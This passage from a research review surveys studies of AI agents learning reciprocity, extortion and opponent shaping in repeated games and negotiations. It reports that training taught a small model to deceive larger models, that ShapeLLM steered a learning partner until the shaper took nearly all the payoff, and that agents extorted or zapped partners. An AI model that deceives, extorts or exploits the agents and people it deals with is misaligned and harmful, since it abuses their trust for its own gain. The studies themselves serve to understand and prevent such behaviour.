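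The same kind of training had made models greedy with copies of themselves and had taught a small model to deceive GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano. But with a partner that reliably retaliated, the most profitable strategy a selfish learner could find was to cooperate.

This is the strongest evidence in the study against exploitability, but it has limits. Each of these runs took about 12 hours on one GPU, while the full run against GPT-OSS-120B took 56. Part of the difference must come from the larger model's slower replies, so the hours are not a reliable measure of how much less practice the new agents had. A small profit may also have gone unnoticed. For example, a player can gain by being greedy in the last round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Trust-and-Split this raises its ten-round average by only about 0.25 points.

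Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. A different learning algorithm, or an opponent with a wider range of strategies, might still find a weakness.

### Asking for tit-for-tat in the prompt

Piche and colleagues tried prompting a model to reciprocate, which would take much less effort than training it. The prompts described tit-for-tat and repeated that following it was "crucial", but of the three games they tried, this worked only in the prisoner's dilemma.

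There, the model only has to copy the partner's last move. In Split No-Comm, it has to compare the values of three kinds of item, work out whether the partner's last proposal was fair, and then calculate its own cooperative or greedy proposal. In Trust-and-Split, it must also check whether the partner lied about its hand. If both players follow tit-for-tat, a single mistaken defection can lead them to keep punishing each other.

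Stronger models might follow the longer prompts easily, so the result is better evidence that small models need training to reciprocate in complicated games than that prompting cannot work for any model.

### Runs that ended in greed

The cross-play averages come from eight training runs per game, which differed only in their random seeds. In each of Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with the payoffs of persistently greedy play. One run in the prisoner's dilemma was also unstable.

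A result by Duque and colleagues may help explain why such runs do not recover. They proved that the extra part of the formula vanishes at an equilibrium, because no move the players still make is better than any other. Constant greed by both sides is an equilibrium, so once training reaches it, the extra part can no longer steer the agents away. Piche and colleagues also describe a technical failure in the poor runs, where the probabilities used in training gradually stopped matching those used to generate the text, and the agents' language drifted until they often broke the required format.

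Greedy runs are easy to detect because the agent earns 27.5 points when playing a copy of itself, instead of nearly 50. A developer can discard them before deployment, though each one wastes about 48 GPU hours of training in Trust-and-Split.

The method also failed to transfer to Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. This is more serious than a few bad seeds because it suggests that success depends on the model a developer starts with. The small networks were unstable too. In their version of the splitting game, Duque and colleagues had to use the best version of an agent from during training instead of the final one.

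### Partners who never retaliate

An agent that resists exploitation may still be too aggressive towards cooperative partners. With unconditional cooperators, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 134.0 to their partners' 102.7 in Split No-Comm and 44.9 to 37.1 in Trust-and-Split. Two cooperators would have earned 127.5 each in the first game and 49.9 each in the second. On average, the trained agents took more than their share in both games, although they would have earned more in Trust-and-Split by cooperating fully.

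The greedy runs account for part of this. Suppose that the two failed runs in each game treated cooperators exactly as other greedy agents did. Removing them from the averages leaves the following approximate results for the six successful runs:

| Game | Agent | Unconditional cooperator | Two cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | 131.4 | 114.2 | 127.5 each |
| Trust-and-Split | 43.0 | 43.6 | 49.9 each |

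On this estimate, the successful agents did not exploit cooperators in Trust-and-Split. Both sides earned less than they could have, by about the same amount. But in Split No-Comm, the successful agents still took more than their share. They earned about 4 points more per round than under full cooperation, and their partners earned about 13 less.

The training doesn't prevent this, because the agent still gets credit for its own gains and a partner that never retaliates gives it no reason to hold back. Tit-for-tat avoids the problem because it copies its partner's cooperation even when it could take more without being punished. The prisoner's dilemma agents learned that strategy, but in a game with many possible proposals, an agent can take slightly more than its share without obviously defecting.

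Aggression took a more visible form in one of the experiments with small networks. Duque and colleagues used Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Players can also zap one another. In the test, five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that picked as much as they could. The value of *β* changed what the agents learned:

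- At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate the apples as fast as possible.
- At 1, the agents guarded a bush each, zapped anyone who approached and picked with moderate restraint.
- At 2, most runs produced agents that left some apples on every bush. They earned the most as a group but were vulnerable to greedy outsiders.

The bush guards had the highest score in the test, 1.63 on a normalised scale, while no other method scored above 0.94. But they zap any agent that comes near, whether or not it would steal. They resist exploitation by keeping all partners away, somewhat like the seller who never lowers the price.

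### Training without the partner's rewards

The formula includes the partner's advantage, so the developer has to know the partner's rewards during training. This is easy in self-play, because the developer sets the rewards for both sides. After training, the agent can play without anyone calculating its partner's rewards.

A deployed agent still needs to recognise a greedy move. This is easy in Trust-and-Split because both players see both hands and both proposals at the end of each round. In a real negotiation, sellers rarely reveal their limits, so a buyer cannot easily tell a greedy price from a fair one.

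*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) removed the need for the partner's rewards even in training, although so far only for small networks. The agent learns to estimate its own future reward from each combination of moves and to predict how the partner will respond to a move. It estimates the partner's reward by swapping the two roles and calculating what it would earn in the partner's place. One strategy maximises the agent's own reward plus this estimate, and another maximises its own reward minus the estimate.

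The agent starts with the cooperative strategy and keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what the agent expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile strategy for a fixed number of rounds and then returns to cooperation.

Morri and colleagues tested both strategies against PPO, a standard learning algorithm whose copies ended up defecting against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and a lone defector 4, an agent that used only the cooperative strategy averaged 0.7 points and the PPO learner 3.7. When the agent could switch strategies, it and the PPO learner together averaged 5.99 points out of a possible 6, whether the agent was frozen or still learning. As with the frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the selfish learner learned to cooperate because its partner reliably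 retaliated.

Retaliation was less useful in a game that depended more on coordination. In CleanUp-Lite, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward, and players can zap each other out of action for five rounds. With a PPO partner, the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the purely cooperative agent. The pair's total reward averaged 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the cooperative one. The results varied too much to show that switching was worse, but the extra zaps brought no visible benefit.

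The swapped-role estimate also assumes that both players have the same possible moves and that the game works the same way for both. Their payoffs can differ, but a buyer and a seller with very different options might not meet these assumptions.

Both methods have mainly shown reciprocity between two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to larger groups by multiplying the advantages of all the other players by the agent's record of past rounds. That record does not identify who caused a loss, so if one of five partners takes too much, the formula discourages the agent from helping any of them, including the four that cooperated. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players partly because a defection then has only one possible source, so the agent can punish the right partner.

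## Learning who the partner is within one game

Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity through its formula for assigning credit. A developer could instead keep the ordinary selfish reward and vary the training partners, so that the agent has to work out from each partner's moves how to treat it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google tried this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents learned to cooperate with each other, although each was rewarded only for its own points.

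The agents were small neural networks that chose between two moves. They were not language models, but like language models they were sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that came before. A sequence model can change its behaviour as the record of the game grows without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

### Learners and random strategies in one pool

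Games lasted 100 rounds. In each round, each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

An agent played half of its training games with another learning agent and half with a player that followed a fixed strategy. Five randomly drawn probabilities defined this strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The fixed-strategy players therefore included near-constant cooperators, near-constant defectors, players resembling tit-for-tat, and many erratic ones. The agent received no label identifying its partner, so it had only the moves to go by.

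Defection is the best response to most such players. Suppose a fixed player looks only at the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability *a* after cooperation and *d* after defection. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point now, whatever the partner does. It also raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by *a* − *d*, and the partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to the agent. Cooperating therefore pays only if

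2 × (*a* − *d*) > 1.

If *a* and *d* are random, this happens one time in eight. The players in the pool also considered their own last move, so the exact share differs, but the pool clearly rewards exploiting anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they devised. PPI trains a network to predict whole games. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and is more likely to choose the move with the better simulated results. With either algorithm, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

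### Two changes that ended cooperation

When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players and trained each agent only with another learner, the agents ended in mutual defection. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained on their own reward had also ended in mutual defection.

In another set of runs, the researchers kept the varied pool but identified each partner in advance. The agent received either a fixed player's five probabilities or a marker showing that its partner was another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection, although they had met the same partners as the cooperative agents.

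Cooperation therefore required both varied partners and a reason for the agents to infer who their partner was. An agent that knows from the start that it faces a learner can keep a separate strategy for learners. Its games with them then resemble training without the pool, which is probably why it defects. A developer who labels each training partner as "cooperative" or "hostile" might accidentally remove the pressure that produced cooperation here.

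The comparison without fixed players is slightly less controlled for PPI, because the researchers also changed the games from which the network first learned to predict. A2C had no such early stage and gave the same result.

### How extortion works

Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in steps to find out why the varied pool leads to cooperation. They first trained an agent only against fixed players. In tests against particular strategies, the agent found the best response to each one during the game. This made it vulnerable to extortion, in which a player rewards its partner's cooperation just enough to keep the partner cooperating while taking most of the gain.

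Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, worked out how to do this with a memory of only one round. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such extorter cooperates with the following probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated,
- 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected,
- 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated,
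- 0 after both defected.

Over a long game, these numbers guarantee that

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1),

whatever the partner does. Mutual defection pays 1 point, so the extorter gains three times as much as its partner from any cooperation between them. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor.

If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The partner gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, or 1.91 per round. The extorter gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, or 3.73. The same four probabilities give these long-run averages with other partners:

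| Partner | Extorter's points per round | Partner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random in half of the rounds | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner that wants only to raise its own score will therefore move down the table until it cooperates in every round. Press and Dyson simulated this with a factor of 5 and a partner that repeatedly made small changes to improve its score. In every run, the partner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extorter's 3.94. They also proved that a longer memory doesn't help the partner escape. An extorter can't raise the factor without limit, because the partner's best score then approaches 1, which leaves the partner nothing to gain by cooperating.

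The partner can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an unfair split in the ultimatum game. Refusing helps only if the extorter is watching and can change its strategy, and not if it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies. It has a factor of 1, so both players gain equally.

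### Two extorters who can still adapt

Weis and colleagues then froze their adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion without being given a formula for it. It earned about 0.9 points per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The researchers could not tell whether the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or the new agent trained against it was less skilled. The A2C exploiter played more erratically and seemed to have found a complicated way to exploit its particular opponent.

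In the last step, two extorters played each other and kept learning. Each made cooperation more rewarding for the other, and both cooperated more in response. This happened within single games at first, and training then strengthened it.

Two copies of the extorter described by Press and Dyson would eventually defect forever and earn 1 point each per round, because neither ever cooperates after a mutual defection. The agents of Weis and colleagues avoided this because each could still adapt to the other. However, depending on the random seed, some pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection.

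Training with the full pool combines these steps. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. They mostly defected once a partner turned out to be a fixed player unlike tit-for-tat.

The agents therefore learned to be kind to partners who could push back and harsh to those who could not. A user might want such an agent, but someone whose own agent is trusting would not want it to face one. Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter only against the agent from the first step, so the exploitability of the final cooperators is unknown.

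### Why a conciliatory agent needs to punish

A conciliatory agent might cooperate with any partner as long as cooperating earns it more than defecting. Such an agent soon stops cooperating with a partner that always defects, so it passes the standard test for exploitation. But against an extorter with a factor of 3, it earns 1.91 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it gives in completely. Tests that used only constant cooperators and constant defectors would miss this problem.

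The same can happen over a price. If the buyer opens at 200 dollars for the bicycle, the seller opens at 300, and the seller comes down 1 dollar for every 3 the buyer goes up, they meet at 275. The buyer keeps 25 of the 100 dollars of surplus, which is better than no deal, and the seller can point to a concession in every round.

Refusing to cooperate with the extorter in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the agent's score by 0.91 points per round and the extorter's by 2.73. An extorter that is still learning then has good reason to become fairer, and *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way. Against an extorter that follows a fixed script, the agent only loses points. The agent cannot know in advance which kind of partner it has, so a sensible agent would refuse for a while and then reconsider.

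People give in to extortion too. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer partners that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew their partner was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate partners averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

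### Language models that steer a learning partner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* presents ShapeLLM, a method for training language models to steer partners who learn by changing their weights. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b-it, the small model that Tennant and colleagues trained with moral rewards. The ordinary learner saw only the last round's moves and updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper played five games in a row with the same learner and saw a running count of every outcome. It updated its weights only after the fifth game, to raise its total reward over all five, so it could learn which moves would change the learner's later behaviour.

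The researchers used five games:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with 4 points for a lone defector instead of 5.
- Matching Pennies, where one player wins a point from the other if they choose the same side of a coin and loses one if they differ.
- Chicken, where two players who both go straight lose 5 points each. If only one swerves, it gets 1 point and the other gets 3. If both swerve, they get 2 each.
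- Stag Hunt, where two players who both hunt the stag get 4 points each and two who both hunt hares get 1 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3.
- A modified prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays the shaper 6 points and its partner the usual 3.

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average points per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, then ordinary learner |
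|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up scoring 0.1 points per round, although always defecting would have earned it at least 1. A fixed extorter could not have pushed a sensible partner that low, and with these payoffs the extorter could never have averaged more than 3.67 points. The shaper went further by changing its play over time. It cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. The learner may have got stuck because an agent that almost never defects has little chance to discover that defecting scores more.

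The learner's starting disposition made little difference to its score. Learners that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time finished with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points per round. However, the shaper withdrew its own cooperation faster from the more cooperative learners.

The shaper's success was not explained by its having more information than its partner. An ordinary learner given a count of the outcomes in the current game still ended up in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the learner did better with this information, but the advantage came from the players' initial habits, since it disappeared when the opponent used different labels for its actions.

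Shaping also improved some results for both sides. In the Stag Hunt, both players settled on the stag when one was a shaper, whereas 90% of runs without a shaper ended with both hunting hares. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led its partner to steady cooperation because the new payoffs made that the shaper's own best outcome. This is weaker evidence that shaping promotes cooperation than it may seem, since with the normal payoffs the shaper used the same ability to take nearly everything. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the joint reward, but in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates while its partner defects, which is a familiar weakness of joint-reward training.

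These experiments used one very small model, which answered with a single word and could not talk to its partner. They also depend on a partner that keeps training on its own games. A company can avoid that risk by not retraining its agents on their negotiations. But the extorters that Weis and colleagues studied did not need their victim's weights to change, so an agent with fixed weights that adapts during a conversation could still be vulnerable.

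### Friendly with copies, harsh with learners

A newer method produced much the same division between partners. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to update an agent's strategy after every 20-round match. Once trained, the network needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves the agent has seen. In the first stage of training, 40% of the partners were copies and 40% were ordinary learners. The rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

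The agent then played 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. With a copy of itself, the agent cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, and results were similar with agents from separate training runs. Lee and colleagues also replayed the games with the agent's final strategy in place from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of those rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how the agent's behaviour changed over time and not on the final strategy alone.

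This agent exploits a partner who merely learns, much as the profit-trained buyer took the most from a begging seller. It would probably exploit a conciliatory agent too.

Lee and colleagues added a defence that the other methods in this section lack. In six further stages, they trained new exploiters against the current agent and added them to its training partners. In Matching Pennies, this lowered the agent's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. That game is zero-sum, so the result doesn't show whether such training would protect cooperation. In the more complex game Coins, the agent learned much like an ordinary learner and did not shape its partners. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of their tournament because it did not match its published results when they checked it.

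### Language models that recognise an opponent

Language models can detect what kind of opponent they have without special training. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies, and they performed about as well as the best of those strategies. When an opponent switched strategies partway through a game, the models responded within a few rounds. The production models that Huynh and colleagues tested adapted much less, though they played in groups of six, where it is harder to see how one player responds to another.

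*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained this ability directly in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model played three games in a row against one opponent from a varied pool, without knowing which one it faced. After each game, it wrote a note on what had gone wrong and what to try next, and it could read this note in later games. The training reward depended on the last game, so the model could use the earlier ones to study its opponent, even if it lost them.

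In tic-tac-toe, the trained model succeeded in 67% of cases against a search program, compared with 41% for the same model trained without this sequence of games. It also drew every game against a stronger version of the program that it had not played in training. In a simple form of poker, it did no better than the model with ordinary training, but even untrained methods already scored close to the maximum.

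Both games are purely competitive, so Yang and colleagues tested whether a model can find and exploit an opponent's habits, not whether it can recognise a partner worth cooperating with. The model's strategy of sacrificing early games to gather information could even do harm in a social dilemma, where a partner like tit-for-tat would respond to an exploratory defection by defecting. Neither *MAGE* nor ShapeLLM trained a language model on a varied pool of partners in a game that rewards cooperation, so the central result of Weis and colleagues still lacks a direct test on language models.

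### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues, whose agents understood their partners' wishes but did not reliably get better deals, also traced where the bargaining went wrong. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and value of the buyer's old car. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on how to exploit it. The advice for terms that only the other side valued was "Never give them away for free".

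Each row of the table shows each side's average result over 100 negotiations, where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average result by 0.069, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and lowered the seller's by 0.044, which could be. These averages appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's knowledge helped neither side, as the buyer's average went from about 0.57 to 0.56 and the seller's fell from about 0.39 to 0.31.

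Another model measured how well the agents understood each other by checking each belief about the partner in their private reasoning against the partner's five strongest priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs were correct. Informed sellers took longer to reach that accuracy.

The agents' problem was in the offers they made. When an agent moved towards something it thought its partner wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own main priorities, and often lost a little. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Knowing more about the buyer's wishes helped sellers satisfy them, but sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred without getting a noticeably higher price. The average difference was less than $1,000.

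The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price either side named than with how much the two sides cared about price. The opening price was not randomized, so this doesn't show that it caused the final price, but the result fits other evidence that language models are prone to anchoring.

Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down a trade before every offer, stating what they would give, what they would ask for in return, and the complete package. The individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one case, the buyer offered a larger down payment if the seller would value the old car at $7,000. In its next plan, the seller offered free accessories if the value went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the seller had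 ignored the buyer's proposed trade.

The standard prompt may have caused some of the soft bargaining. It told both sides that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal better than walking away was better than none, so the agents were conciliatory partly because they were instructed to be. The advice on exploiting the partner's priorities evidently did not outweigh these instructions. DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results as an informed seller, with a gain of 0.070 for the buyer. As a buyer, it was more accommodating than Qwen, so the buyer's behaviour depends more on the model.

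Neither model had trained on this task. Cosentino and colleagues suggest training agents on whole negotiations instead of improving single replies. Weis and colleagues trained their agents in a similar way. The agents never had to describe their partner, and their reward depended on how well they played against it.
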